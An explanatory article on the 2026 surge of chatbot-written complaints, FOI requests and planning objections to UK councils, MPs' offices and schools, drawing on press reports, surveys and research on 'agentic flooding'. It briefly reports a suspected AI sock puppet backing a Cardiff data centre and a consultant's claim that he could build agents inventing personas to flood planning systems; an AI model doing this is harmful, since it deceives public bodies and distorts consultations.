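# AI-written complaints to UK public bodies in 2026

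## What was reported in November 2026, and which public bodies were involved?

"AI clog" is a British press name for backlogs in public offices that staff blame on complaints, information requests and legal challenges written with AI chatbots. The Guardian used it on 8 November 2026 in the headline "'AI clog': UK public bodies battle onslaught of chatbot-generated complaints". The French news site Yaktu reproduces the headline in *Au Royaume-Uni, les organismes publics reçoivent un afflux de plaintes* (2026). The Guardian reported the same problem in MPs' offices, local authorities, schools, courts and businesses. A person can produce a long, formal letter with a chatbot in minutes, but staff need far longer to check it and reply.

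These letters are AI-written complaints in the loose sense that a person sends them and a chatbot has drafted all or part of the text. The recipient usually cannot tell how much the chatbot wrote.

The Chinese news site ifeng, in *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), gave one of the fuller accounts of The Guardian's story. The article lists adult social care, refuse collection, parking penalties and planning applications among the subjects of the complaints. LLG, the association of council lawyers, said most complaints had grown to as much as ten times their former length. The GMB, a trade union with members among MPs' staff, said the caseload in some offices had doubled or more. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26.

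These reports are not equally strong. The Transport for London figure is a count, but it is only 5% above the previous peak, which does not seem to justify the word "onslaught". The doubling reported by the GMB is a much larger rise, but it concerns "some offices" and comes from a union, whose job is to speak up about its members' workload. The Russian daily Kommersant (2026), in an item whose headline begins with *The Guardian*, quotes LLG's chief executive, Deborah Evans, as seeing similar problems in every sector. She also called AI an excellent tool for getting things done quickly and said it lets people write complaints that sound highly professional.

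### The caseworker's estimate

The most widely repeated quote came from Hollie Wickens, a senior caseworker in a Labour MP's office. Caseworkers help constituents with individual problems, such as a stalled benefit claim or a damp council flat. Wickens told The Guardian, "It started as a trickle in 2024 and now it's an onslaught." According to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies' Workload* (2026), about half the emails to her office now involve some form of AI, and this correspondence means her team takes longer to handle complaints and requests.

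The estimate of half is for a single inbox. The House of Commons has 650 members, and their constituencies differ in age, income and the problems people bring, so the figure cannot be applied to the whole country. "Some form of AI" is also a broad category, covering both constituents who paste a chatbot's letter into an email without reading it and those who write every word themselves, then use software to tidy the grammar.

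A share of one half also doesn't imply that the office receives twice as many emails as before, because some of these constituents would have written without a chatbot. Wickens's "trickle" and "onslaught" describe the growth in AI-related emails, not the total number.

The estimate is at least plausible. In *Drowning in slop*, the political writer Sam Freedman (2026) cites a survey that found 63% of the British population had used ChatGPT or a competitor by May 2026, though trying a chatbot once is a much lower bar than using one to write to an MP.

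### How the story and the phrase spread

Within about a day the story had appeared in Russian, Arabic, Chinese and French, and some details had changed. Kommersant placed Wickens in the Labour Party itself, which would make her a party official, and translated her "onslaught" as "avalanche". Yaktu, which produces its summaries with AI tools, translated "caseworker" as *travailleuse sociale*, a social worker. In the United Arab Emirates, Al Bayan's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يُغرق الهيئات البريطانية بالشكاوى* (2026) said AI was drowning British public bodies in complaints. A more consequential change appeared in English within hours. BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*, a summary of about sixty words, reported that half of the office's emails "are written by artificial intelligence", when the original claim was that they "involve some form of AI".

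The name "AI clog" appears to date from The Guardian's headline. The quotation marks there suggest that somebody had said it, but ifeng repeats the phrase without attributing it to anyone. HRreview's *AI claims clog Employment Tribunal as HR faces cost, delays and risk* uses "clog" as a verb, and there is no sign that The Guardian borrowed it from there. By 9 November the trade press was using the phrase as an ordinary noun. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* described an "AI clog" that was stretching budgets and causing problems for courts and lawyers.

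Researchers already had a term, "agentic flooding", for surges in demand on government services caused by the public's use of AI. It is broader than the press name because it also covers benefit applications and other requests that are not complaints.

### Chatbots and their errors

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT (released in November 2022), Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage with plausible words. To write a complaint, a user types a few lines about what went wrong and asks for a formal letter. The user can then ask for legal grounds or a firmer tone, and later paste in the council's reply and ask for a rebuttal. Each step takes a minute or two and requires no knowledge of the law.

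Freedman cites a classification of requests to the Gemini chatbot in which 1% concerned dealings with government, and estimates that this amounts to around 2 billion requests a year for Gemini alone. The figure covers dealings of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how many people are complaining.

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact. The standard example is an invented court case. A model trained on thousands of case citations can combine a party's name, a year and a court into a citation that looks exactly like a real one. TechRadar blames part of the problem on users who take the chatbot for an expert in every subject and forget that it can hallucinate. Some letters instead cite overseas judgments that have no force in the UK, according to ifeng, and staff still have to read on in case there is a genuine grievance.

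AI-written complaints often have a real grievance behind them. An article in Local Government Lawyer, a trade publication, points to the benefit for people who previously had difficulty writing formal correspondence. A tenant with a broken boiler can now use a chatbot to write a persuasive letter that they could not have written alone.

### The main ways to challenge a public body

A UK resident can pursue a grievance against a public body through five main routes. They differ in whether anyone has to answer, and only the last regularly costs the sender money.

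Writing to the local MP is free. No law requires MPs to reply, but those who ignore constituents risk losing votes. An MP cannot overturn a council's decision but can write to the council or a minister on a constituent's behalf, so one email may create work for two offices.

Most grievances go first through the public body's own complaints procedure, which is also free. According to the article in Local Government Lawyer, public bodies have legal duties to consider, verify and meaningfully respond to complaints and requests. How strict these duties are depends on the service. In England, regulations require NHS bodies and councils' adult social care departments to answer complaints, whereas the deadline for answering a complaint about a missed bin collection generally comes from the council's own policy or an ombudsman's code. Anyone may object to a planning application for free, and the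 council must take relevant objections into account before it decides, but it need not reply to each objector.

If the body's answer does not settle the matter, the next step is usually an ombudsman, an independent office that investigates unresolved complaints for free. The ombudsmen for central and local government may decline to investigate, but the law requires them to give reasons for declining. The right ombudsman or complaints body depends on the subject. *Generative complaints*, an article on complaints bodies and AI, lists among others the Housing Ombudsman, for residents of social housing in England, the Independent Case Examiner, for certain complaints about state benefits, and the Financial Ombudsman Service, for consumers' complaints about financial services. The pressure is therefore not limited to bodies that handle complaints about the state.

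A freedom of information (FOI) request is a request for recorded information held by a public authority. It is not strictly a complaint, but people often use it to gather material for a dispute. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, the authority must normally respond within 20 working days. It cannot charge a fee merely for receiving the request, but it may refuse a request that would cost too much to answer. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the regulator for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, while Scotland has a separate Act and its own commissioner. The ICO's guidance, *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence*, includes text that authorities can use on their websites to ask people to check a chatbot's wording before they send it.

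The last route is a court or tribunal. Once somebody has filed a valid claim, the court has to deal with it, and an opponent who fails to respond may lose by default. Courts generally charge a fee to start a claim, with reductions for people on low incomes, and the loser of a larger case usually has to pay part of the winner's legal costs. Many tribunals are cheaper, and a motorist can challenge a council parking penalty at an independent tribunal for free. Employment tribunals have also been free to claimants since 2017, when the Supreme Court struck down fees the government had introduced in 2013. Chatbots take a lawyer's place mostly for litigants in person, who bring or defend a case without a lawyer.

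Complaining cost little, so the main limits on the number of complaints were the effort of writing one and the need to know where to send it. Officials and researchers call such obstacles friction, whether or not anyone intended them. Freedman argues that modern states rely heavily on friction, often deliberately, and have built regulatory and legal routes on the assumption that only a small number of the people entitled to use them will do so.

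### The sequence of events in 2026

The Guardian's report of 8 November came after six months in which regulators, researchers and journalists had each described part of the problem. The ICO issued its guidance in early May, announced in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026). Eichler wrote in *ICO issues guidance on AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) that FOI officers had already been reporting requests that misquoted or misread the law. On 6 August The Economist published an article on the growing backlog in employment tribunals. An accompanying leader, extracted in The Living Library, used the term "agentic flooding" and warned of a tragedy of the commons, in which each person's reasonable use of a shared service ruins it for everyone. The blog Memex, in *Wednesday 19 August, 2026*, expressed surprise that a magazine that prides itself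 on sobriety had run the headline "How AI is breaking the British state". Also in August, Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin and Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI published their research paper on agentic flooding. They had collected 84 cases across 11 countries in which public bodies or credible observers attributed a surge in requests to AI, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*. Freedman's essay on whether the state could survive the rise of AI followed on 14 October.

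## Why can a letter written in minutes take hours to answer?

A chatbot saves the writer of a complaint effort that scholars of public administration count as part of "administrative burden", their term for the time, effort and distress of dealing with the state. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides this burden into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Its examples are mostly American benefits, student aid and voter registration, but the categories fit a British complaint reasonably well.

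Learning costs are the effort of finding out what a service offers, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Surveys found that 43% of the people entitled to the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American benefit for low-paid workers, did not know it existed. A British tenant may likewise not know that the Housing Ombudsman exists, or that the landlord's own complaints procedure comes first. A chatbot can explain both in one reply.

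Compliance costs are the forms, evidence and deadlines. A chatbot can help with these by turning a tenant's scattered notes into a dated, formal letter. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the loss of control people feel when an official decides their case. According to Tes, a magazine for teachers, parents who had bad experiences of education themselves may be reluctant to complain to a school in person, and AI can make them more confident about their literacy.

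### The decision to write

In a simple economic model of how these costs affect the number of letters, a person writes when the benefit they expect exceeds the cost of writing. Suppose a driver thinks she has a one-in-five chance of getting a £70 parking penalty cancelled, so a letter is worth £14 to her on average. If writing it would take an evening that she values at £30, she pays the penalty. If a chatbot cuts the cost to £2, she writes, although neither the penalty nor her chance of success has changed.

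*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses this model to explain why AI could increase demand. It says AI could also raise the expected benefit, for instance by making a submission more persuasive, but the reduced effort alone may be enough to increase demand. In German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, claimants now challenge refusals more often when a lot of money is at stake, and the paper reports no evidence that their chances of success have improved.

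The model is a poor description of any one person. Moynihan and colleagues cite research in which people favour the present over the future, stick with their current situation, and give up at hurdles that look trivial to the administrator who designed them. People also care about fair treatment at least as much as about the outcome, so somebody may spend three evenings on a complaint worth £20 because a council officer was rude.

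The model works better for whole populations. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports rose by 33%, according to research that Schmitz and colleagues cite. The app made reporting easier without involving chatbots. Small hurdles can deter many people, so removing one may lead to more letters than the minutes saved would suggest.

Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, described how much easier it might become to complain in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*. He asked OpenClaw, an AI agent, whether his council tax band was fair compared with his neighbours'. (Council tax is a local tax on homes, and the band determines the bill.) The agent reported that his band was higher than all of theirs and suggested next steps.

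Loosemore stopped it there. He believes that if he had let it continue, it would have compared floor areas from energy certificates, measured his neighbours' extensions on maps, downloaded old sale prices, and then written and submitted an appeal. He put his own effort at one click and his cost at about 12p.

The 12p is an estimate of what an appeal would have cost. The agent never wrote one, although people sometimes retell the story as if it had. Loosemore accepts that he might have lost, but doesn't mention that a review can also move a band up, a risk that remains however little the letter costs. Still, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the point. At 12p, an appeal is worth sending for a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving £200.

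### Agentic flooding

Loosemore was warning of agentic flooding. Schmitz and colleagues define this as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service that AI agents cause and that substantially strains the service. By this definition, a council is not being flooded if it receives twice as many planning objections but has the staff to read them, or if an unpopular new parking scheme, rather than AI agents, caused the extra letters.

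Schmitz and colleagues use "agentic" for any system built on a language model that has some autonomy and access to tools. They include ordinary consumer chatbots because these can usually search the web. The term can mislead, since most people would take an AI agent to be something like OpenClaw, software that carries out a task over several steps with little supervision. In 87% of the 84 cases they collected, the mechanism was a language model producing legally sophisticated text cheaply. People generally found the right address or web page, pasted in the text and sent it themselves. The cases did not yet show agents navigating government websites on their own.

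AI agents may already be submitting more forms than the cases suggest, because officials are less likely to notice them. A twelve-page letter full of statutes attracts attention, but an online form with five short boxes looks much the same whether a person or an agent completed it. The complaints in the British news reports, though, involve people using a chatbot and sending the result by email.

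Quantitative flooding, one of two forms of flooding, is an increase in the number of requests. People who would not have written before may start writing, or the same people may write more often. Local Government Lawyer suggests that some people may now send requests to several public bodies at once because the text is instant and free. Businesses have a similar incentive. Claims management companies, which pursue compensation in return for a share of it, were already sending template claims in bulk before chatbots existed.

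Qualitative flooding is an increase in the complexity of each request. A tenant still sends one letter, but it is now ten pages long instead of one and contains legal arguments. Schmitz and colleagues classed 90% of their cases as qualitative and 60% as quantitative, including half that were both. These cases were publicly reported, not randomly sampled, so the percentages are not estimates for public services in general. But they suggest that counting letters will miss much of what officials are complaining about.

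### One complaint on an official's desk

In this invented example, a council tenant has mould in her daughter's bedroom, and the repair team has missed two appointments. She types three sentences into a chatbot and emails the council the nine-page complaint it produces. The council is a social landlord in England, so it must follow the Housing Ombudsman's *Complaint Handling Code*, which has been statutory since April 2024. A complaints officer has five working days to acknowledge, define and log the complaint, then ten more to answer it in full.

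The officer first has to work out what happened. In a complaint about a damp bedroom, for example, the mould might first appear on page three, after two pages on the duties of public authorities, and the missed appointments on page five, without dates. The London borough of Barnet's advice page, *Using AI to help you with your complaint*, warns residents that genuine concerns sometimes get lost in the AI-assisted version. The council says it may ask for a shorter, clearer letter before it starts on the complaint. That saves reading time but adds another exchange of emails before anyone deals with the damp.

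Next the officer has to separate the demands. The landlord must record the repair as a service request and treat only the missed appointments as a complaint. On page six, the tenant asks for every record the council holds about them, which is a request under data protection law, with its own one-month deadline and probably a different team to handle it. On page eight, the tenant calls for the housing director to resign. The officer then writes what the Housing Ombudsman calls the "complaint definition", a statement of how the landlord understands the complaint and what the resident wants. If any part is unclear, the officer must ask the resident.

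The officer also has to check the law cited in the letter. Section 11 of the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985 is real and requires landlords to keep the structure of a home in repair. Whether it helps this tenant depends on what is causing the damp, so somebody has to look at the inspection report. The letter also cites a Court of Appeal judgment that the chatbot made up. Establishing that it doesn't exist takes longer than confirming a real judgment, which can take a single search. A failed search might only mean a misspelt name or a wrong year, so the officer may end up asking the council's solicitor. Claire Pannell, the senior lawyer at Anthem Schools Trust, which runs 15 schools, told Tes that non-existent legislation is the most confusing part of such complaints and takes extra time to unpick.

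The officer cannot dismiss the letter just because it contains a false citation. The ICO says freedom of information requests can be valid even when they contain inaccuracies, and a tenant who cites a non-existent case may still have a mouldy bedroom.

The rules on how much an officer must answer are less clear than staff sometimes suggest. The law firm CMS advises in *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* that organisations commonly do not have to engage with every point in a sprawling submission. The Housing Ombudsman's code seems stricter, since it requires landlords to address all points, give clear reasons and refer to the relevant policy and law where appropriate. But this duty covers only the points in the complaint definition, which the landlord writes, so an officer who fairly reduces a nine-page letter to two issues has to answer only those two.

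An officer may be reluctant to shorten the reply that much because a tenant who feels that the council has ignored something can take the complaint to the second stage without explaining why. A different person must then consider it and answer within 20 working days of acknowledging it. After that, the tenant can go to the ombudsman. The officer may therefore think it safer to spend an afternoon replying to all 14 numbered paragraphs, even if the code does not require it.

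These rules apply to social landlords. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Complaint Handling Code* (2024) sets similar timescales for other complaints about English councils. It does so only as advice and guidance, and it excludes complaints that have their own statutory procedure.

The work may continue after the reply. Etherington (2026) writes in *The “Inequality of Arms” Problem* that people dealing with professional regulators can now generate extensive correspondence within minutes of receiving a response. In the housing example, if a related new complaint arrives before the first-stage answer, the landlord normally has to address it in that answer. The landlord can extend the deadline, usually by no more than ten working days.

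Forceful language and legal threats can also make recipients defensive and prevent an informal solution, according to CMS. For example, a phone call and a new date might have been enough to resolve the missed appointments.

### The arithmetic of longer letters

Longer letters can add more work than a rise in the number of letters, as a rough calculation shows. The figures are illustrative and do not come from any public body. If reading, checking and answering takes three minutes a page, an office that receives 100 two-page letters has 10 hours of work. If the same 100 people send 20-page letters instead, it has 100 hours of work. If 30% more letters arrive as well, the total is 130 hours.

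If the office limits how many letters one person may send, and the limit removes all 30 extra letters, the office still has 100 hours of work, ten times what it started with. This is why Schmitz and colleagues say that limits on the number of requests are unlikely to ease qualitative flooding.

The calculation probably exaggerates the effect of length. Twenty pages is the upper end of what council lawyers have described, since LLG spoke of complaints growing to as much as ten times their former length. Staff can also skim repetition. More importantly, some tasks, such as logging the case, finding the file and ringing the repair team, take the same time however long the letter is. The last column below adds one hour per letter for these tasks.

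| Letters received | Three minutes a page | Three minutes a page plus one hour a letter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 letters of 2 pages | 10 hours | 110 hours |
| 100 letters of 20 pages | 100 hours | 200 hours |
| 130 letters of 20 pages | 130 hours | 260 hours |

When the fixed hour is included, longer letters increase the work by less than a factor of two, instead of a factor of ten. The limit also looks more useful, because it saves 60 of the 150 extra hours, compared with 30 of 120 in the simpler version. An office would need to know how its staff spend their time to tell which column it resembles. Length may hardly matter for a complaint that needs a home visit, but it may account for most of the work on one that staff settle entirely on paper.

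### Effort as a sign of need

AI-written complaints cause unease partly because officials can no longer infer effort from a long, careful letter. In 2019, an official who received four careful pages could infer that the writer had spent an evening on them and so probably had a real problem. Some economists defend hurdles in public services in a similar way, arguing that a tedious form costs the state little and discourages people who would gain little from applying.

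Chatbots make a letter's polish a weaker sign of how much the matter troubles its sender. In The Irish Times' *Problem at work?* (2025), a columnist who had only visited an office asked a chatbot designed for employees to write a letter about the building having far more male than female lavatories. Within seconds it produced what the columnist called an "unnervingly persuasive" indictment. The columnist worries that complaint handlers will be tempted to stop reading carefully.

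Even before chatbots, effort was a poor measure of need. In the cost model, people write when the benefit exceeds the cost to them, and that cost varies greatly. A retired solicitor with a grievance worth £50 might write a good letter for £20 worth of trouble. The same letter might cost a care worker on night shifts £400 in lost sleep and worry, which is more than their £300 grievance is worth, so only the solicitor would write. If a chatbot reduces the cost to £5 for everyone, the care worker writes too, and the office receives a letter about the more serious problem. It also receives one from somebody with a £10 grievance who would never have written before.

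The research on administrative burden mostly supports this objection. *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation* (Herd, Hoynes and colleagues, 2023) argues that burdens are a key source of inequality as well as a consequence. Moynihan and colleagues report that learning costs help explain why people with less education, or with language barriers, take up fewer of the programmes open to them. They also describe an experiment in which low-income students with good grades received information about suitable colleges and the real cost of attending, along with vouchers for free applications. Those students were 46% more likely than a control group to attend a selective institution. They already had the ability, so their earlier lack of applications was weak evidence about who deserved a place.

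This evidence is American and concerns benefits and college places, which have fairly clear tests of who qualifies. Complaints have no equivalent test, so the evidence does not settle whether complaints that took more effort to make were better founded than easy ones. But it gives reason to doubt that the people who stayed silent had nothing to complain about. The Housing Ombudsman similarly tells landlords that low numbers of complaints may mean residents are unable to complain.

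The effort of writing a complaint kept numbers down, whether or not it deterred the right people. Schmitz and colleagues found that the more severely affected services had relied on this deterrent, much as Freedman says modern states do in general. Without it, an office can be short of staff even if every new complaint is justified.

Chatbots may also hide signs of need that officials used to see. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) points out that agencies also benefit when AI makes a complaint clearer, but Barnet Council warns residents that AI can mask their vulnerabilities. The Housing Ombudsman's code requires landlords to consider whether a resident is vulnerable when they decide how to handle a complaint. A housing officer might once have been able to tell from a halting, misspelt note that the writer was ill or struggling with English. A chatbot's version may be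 clearer but hide those signs by making the writer sound like a solicitor.

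## What are MPs' offices, councils and schools seeing?

Staff in MPs' offices, councils and schools say that letters have become longer and more legalistic, and that complaints are harder to close. Few of them have measured the change. There are some totals for planning objections, and several organisations have surveyed schools, but nearly all the other evidence is what caseworkers, lawyers and head teachers have told journalists.

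### MPs' offices

The evidence from MPs' offices is testimony from staff and their union, the GMB. The union says that caseloads have at least doubled in some offices and that AI has not lightened the load on staff, ifeng reports. Caseworkers can use chatbots too, for instance to summarise a long email or draft a letter to a minister, but if the union is right, any time this saves does not make up for the extra work.

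A doubled caseload is a stronger claim than a doubled inbox, because a case is one constituent's problem, however many emails they send about it. The GMB's statement therefore implies that more people are asking for help, or that the same people are asking about more things. Making letters easier to write could well have that effect, since mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) lists letters to elected representatives among the kinds of contact that people make less often because of the effort involved.

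However, the union's statement, as ifeng reports it, does not give the number of offices or a starting date. The date matters because more than half of the MPs elected in July 2024 were new to the House of Commons. A new MP's office starts with few cases and accumulates them over its first years, whether or not constituents use AI, so it might easily have twice as many in 2026 as in late 2024. A doubling in the office of an MP who has held the seat since 2010 would be much better evidence. Wickens's estimate cannot confirm the GMB's claim either, because it covers emails rather than cases.

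### Complaints to councils

The longest complaint that LLG's council lawyers know of runs to about 200 pages, according to ifeng. At the earlier illustration's rate of three minutes a page, one officer would need ten hours to read, check and answer it. That complaint is an extreme case, and LLG's claim of up to tenfold growth in most complaints would matter far more if it were true across a whole council.

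LLG's figure probably does not represent council complaints as a whole. Council lawyers see the complaints that a complaints officer could not settle, or that threaten legal action, and these have always been longer. Most complaints about missed bins never reach them. The figure is therefore best read as the impression of the staff who deal with the hardest complaints.

Deborah Evans of LLG said in 2026 that the problem "probably started to become noticeable about six months ago" and then ramped up, according to Peters's article *Drowning in AI tide* in the local government magazine The MJ. Wickens dates the first trickle earlier, to 2024, and school leaders were already calling the problem unsustainable in July 2025. The gap may only mean that complaints take months to get from a front desk to a lawyer, but these accounts are also recollections.

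Evans's members notice AI most in education, adult social care, housing and planning. Alison McKenzie-Folan, policy lead for digital leadership at Solace, the association of senior council officers, told Peters that councils were increasingly seeing AI drive up the volume of complaints, appeals and information requests. Amardeep Gill of the law firm Trowers & Hamlins described an endless back and forth on certain types of complaint, but neither Gill nor McKenzie-Folan gave figures.

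Parking appeals should be easier to measure than social care complaints, because every penalty has a reference number and every appeal has an outcome. Peters reports that many residents now draft parking appeals with AI. Transport for London has also seen more appeals that it suspects a chatbot wrote, according to ifeng. These suspicions depend on staff recognising AI text, so the rise may partly reflect staff starting to look for it.

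### Planning objections

Councils often publish the number of objections to a planning application, but the totals are easy to misread because planning permission does not depend on a vote. A council has to decide each application by its development plan, which sets out its policies for building in the area, and by "material considerations", the legal term for other matters relevant to planning. These can include loss of daylight, overlooking, traffic, flood risk and harm to a listed building, but generally not a fall in the value of a neighbouring house or dislike of the developer.

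One short letter that points out a real flood risk can therefore count for more than a thousand long ones about house prices. A valid point also doesn't become a stronger ground for refusal when a thousand people make it. But the number of objections can matter indirectly. In many councils, enough objections move the decision from a planning officer to a committee of councillors, who have to face the objectors at the next election, so a campaign still has a reason to send as many letters as it can.

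The clearest count of AI-written objections comes from Manchester, where an AI-driven campaign generated at least 1,588 objections to one application in 2025. Peters calls the campaign "confirmed" but doesn't say who confirmed it.

A large number of complaints is weak evidence of AI by itself. Gogarty (2026), in *An AI sock puppet might be Cardiff data centre’s only supporter*, reports that a proposed data centre in Cardiff drew more than 3,000 objections, which campaigners call the most in Welsh planning history. The objectors had ordinary reasons to write. The building would replace a 1,000-space park and ride for a hospital's staff and patients, and gas turbines might power it for years until it could connect to the national grid. Gogarty instead suspects AI on the supporters' side, where almost nobody spoke up for the scheme except one online account that may be a sock puppet, a false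 identity used to simulate independent support.

Objectors also organised mass letter-writing long before chatbots. Nissa Shahid, who leads on digital town planning at the engineering firm Arup, told a London Assembly hearing in October 2026 that opponents of a development used to all send in the same template, and "Now they can do it with AI." *AI planning tool had ‘personality’ bent on rejecting applications* (Osley, 2026), a Camden New Journal article, reports her testimony. Andrew Boff, an independent Assembly member, pointed out that councils had always dealt with petitions and asked whether complaining about this was like complaining about the weather. Mike Kiely, chair of the Planning Officers Society, replied that "This all costs money."

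Kiely has a point, because chatbots remove the identical wording that made templates quick to process. An officer who receives 500 copies of one letter can read it once and count the rest. If a chatbot words each letter differently, somebody has to read all 500 to find out whether any of them contains a ground that the others missed. A petition takes even less work than a template, since its signatures arrive on one document.

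Some objectors pay for the text. Shahid told the hearing that a generated response to an application now costs £99. She said such submissions could look impressive without much substance, and that planners often heard in their legal sessions of material in which "half the stuff has been made up". She said the public was flooding Greater Cambridge's planning service with AI-written responses. This is one well-placed professional's account, and Osley gives no figure for Cambridge. Customers of the £99 service may take a document's length as a sign of its value, but the council is interested only in its planning grounds.

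Kiely asked two free chatbots, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, to object to a neighbour building a house at the end of their garden. Each produced four or five pages that he called "complete rubbish". This was an informal test of one scenario, and he was the only judge. If he gave the chatbots no drawings or address, they could have done little more than list the usual grounds for objection. A resident who uploads the plans and the council's policies might get a better objection, but it would still be long.

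So far, automated objections on a much larger scale are a forecast. Peters writes that a resident could already use AI to scan every planning notice within three miles and object to each one. Chris de Gruben, of the consultancy Artefact, told the London Assembly that he could build agents that invent personas and submit their comments to planning systems. He gave no example of anyone doing this to a council.

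Councils also receive AI-written responses to consultations on local plans, which set out where an area's new homes, shops and roads should go. English councils have had to consult the public at two stages, Regulation 18 (the early proposals) and Regulation 19 (the version the council intends to submit for examination). The study of agentic flooding by Schmitz and colleagues used these consultations as one of its two British examples. Local Government Lawyer reports that the volume and complexity of responses had risen, and that the most exposed services were those that accept free text of unlimited length through open digital channels.

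As with every case in the study, the evidence on consultations is what officials or observers believe, and Schmitz said the method supports no causal or quantitative conclusions. Long responses can create more work in a local plan consultation than in a planning application. An application concerns one site, but a local plan may cover hundreds of sites and policies, and a chatbot can produce a separate comment on each. The council then has to summarise the main issues for the planning inspector who examines the plan.

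### School complaints

There is more survey evidence about schools than about MPs' offices or councils, though much of it comes from organisations that represent schools or sell them advice. The most detailed survey on AI is by Browne Jacobson, a law firm that advises schools on parental complaints. Leaders representing more than 1,000 schools in England took part in March 2026. There were fewer respondents than schools, because the head of an academy trust, a charity that runs several schools, may answer for 20 of them.

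Browne Jacobson has published two figures for its main result, the share of school leaders seeing more complaints that AI seems to have written or polished. Its press release gives 45%, while *School leaders navigate SEND reform, financial pressures* (2026) gives 90% for what seems to be the same question. The higher figure might combine two answers, such as a slight and a large increase, or somebody may have copied it from the previous finding, that 90% of leaders say parents escalate complaints more quickly than two years ago. The lower figure is safer to use.

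Of the people Browne Jacobson surveyed who had received such complaints, 89% said they were longer and more complex, 81% said the tone was more formal or legalistic, and 71% said they contained AI-generated legal references or precedents. Council staff describe similar changes. Sixty-three percent also said parents were less willing to talk once they had used AI to draft a complaint. The chatbot's combative style may cause this, but parents who have already given up on talking to the school may also be the most likely to ask a chatbot for a formal letter.

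Schools Week's *Huge rise in parent complaints driven by AI, headteachers warn* cites a second survey, which used a lower threshold. The data, from Teacher Tapp, which polls teachers through an app, suggest that 61% of heads have noticed AI in complaints they received. That figure would include a head who has noticed it once in two years as well as one who sees it every week. Neither survey measured what share of complaints AI wrote. John Walker, a partner at PHP Law, estimated that AI wrote a third of the complaints he handles, but schools are more likely to send difficult complaints to a lawyer.

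#### Are there more complaints, or only longer ones?

School leaders disagree about whether AI has increased the number of complaints. In Tes' *Schools face ‘unsustainable’ rise in AI-generated complaints* (2025), Lawrence Foley, chief executive of Future Academies, said its ten schools were receiving five or six long, AI-generated letters a week, or roughly one per school every fortnight. One, for a hearing about a pupil's permanent exclusion, ran to 45 pages. At Anthem Schools Trust, Claire Pannell saw a significant increase in the proportion of complaints that AI had clearly written, but no increase in the total. Hannah Carter, a head in Kent, also told Tes that AI-generated complaints had risen while complaints overall had not.

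Pannell's and Carter's accounts suggest that many parents who use a chatbot would have complained anyway. Both women had reason to notice a rise in complaints, and neither reported one. Their accounts come from one trust and one school, so they cannot rule out a national rise. Pannell did say that each complaint took longer.

Parents made over five million complaints to schools in a year, according to the *School Complaints Report 2025* (2025) from Parentkind, a charity that works with parents and schools. This is the largest number in the debate, but it isn't specific to AI. Irwin Mitchell's *What can the government do to reduce the 'tsunami' of trivial complaints* (2025) cites Parentkind's research that 38% of parents had made a formal complaint and that heads deal with five complaints a week on average. At that rate, England's schools, of which there are about 24,000, would receive 4.7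 million complaints over a 39-week school year. The weekly average and the annual total may therefore be the same estimate in two forms.

Some trusts also report far fewer than five complaints a week. The head of Bellevue Education Trust told Schools Week that he had received 13 in the previous year, most of them generated with AI, though his head teachers had dealt with "significantly more". Pioneer Educational Trust had received six in six months. Schools Week describes the five million as formal complaints, but a total that large must include many that never went beyond the head's office. Comparisons between years are reliable only if "complaint" means the same thing in both.

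Schools were also under strain from parents for other reasons. The Association of School and College Leaders (ASCL) surveyed its members in February 2026 and received 1,759 responses. ASCL (2026) reports that 95% had personally received complaints about school rules being applied to the parent's own child in the past year, and 73% had dealt with subject access requests used in a challenging or excessive way. (A subject access request asks an organisation for the personal data it holds on someone.) A chatbot makes such a request very easy to write, but none of the questions mentioned AI, so we can't tell from the survey how many parents used one. Parentkind's chief policy officer, Frank Young, told Tes that WhatsApp groups give parents "permission" to complain, because they see two or three others doing it.

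#### What the letters are about

Some of the grievances are small. At a primary school in Norwich, a teacher taped over a child's verruca for a gymnastics lesson. The next morning the head received a four-page formal complaint alleging a breach of human rights. She told Schools Week she spent hours on it and found nothing of substance. The deputy head of a grammar school in Kent received 58 pages about exams and said the main complaint and what the parent wanted got lost in them.

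Nearly all the leaders who spoke to Schools Week said they had not upheld the AI-generated complaints. This is weak evidence that the complaints lacked merit, because schools and their governors judge complaints against themselves at the first stages, and the leaders did not say how often they upheld complaints that parents wrote unaided. Antonia Spinks, Pioneer's chief executive, said families who sent complaints in inflamed language were often grappling with something the school did not know about. Carolyn Ellis-Gage runs a special school in Norwich where many parents have particularly low literacy. She called AI "quite enabling for our parents", who often find it very hard to set out a concern and follow a complaints procedure.

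One letter can also reach several organisations. Foley told Tes that parents were increasingly going straight to Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, and to the agency that deals with serious misconduct by teachers. The Department for Education and other bodies then write to the trust for assurances, so the trust has to respond about the same incident more than once. The department has since worked with Parentkind on a complaints guide that tells parents to be clear and relevant and to use AI "with caution", according to CMS.

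### Why longer letters delay other people

English councils cannot easily hire more staff when letters grow longer, because they have to set a balanced budget each year and normally cannot borrow to pay for day-to-day services. The number of hours available to answer letters is therefore more or less fixed for the year. Local government insiders told Peters that councils could not currently afford the staff to handle the number of complaints, and TechRadar also describes growing workloads without any extra budget.

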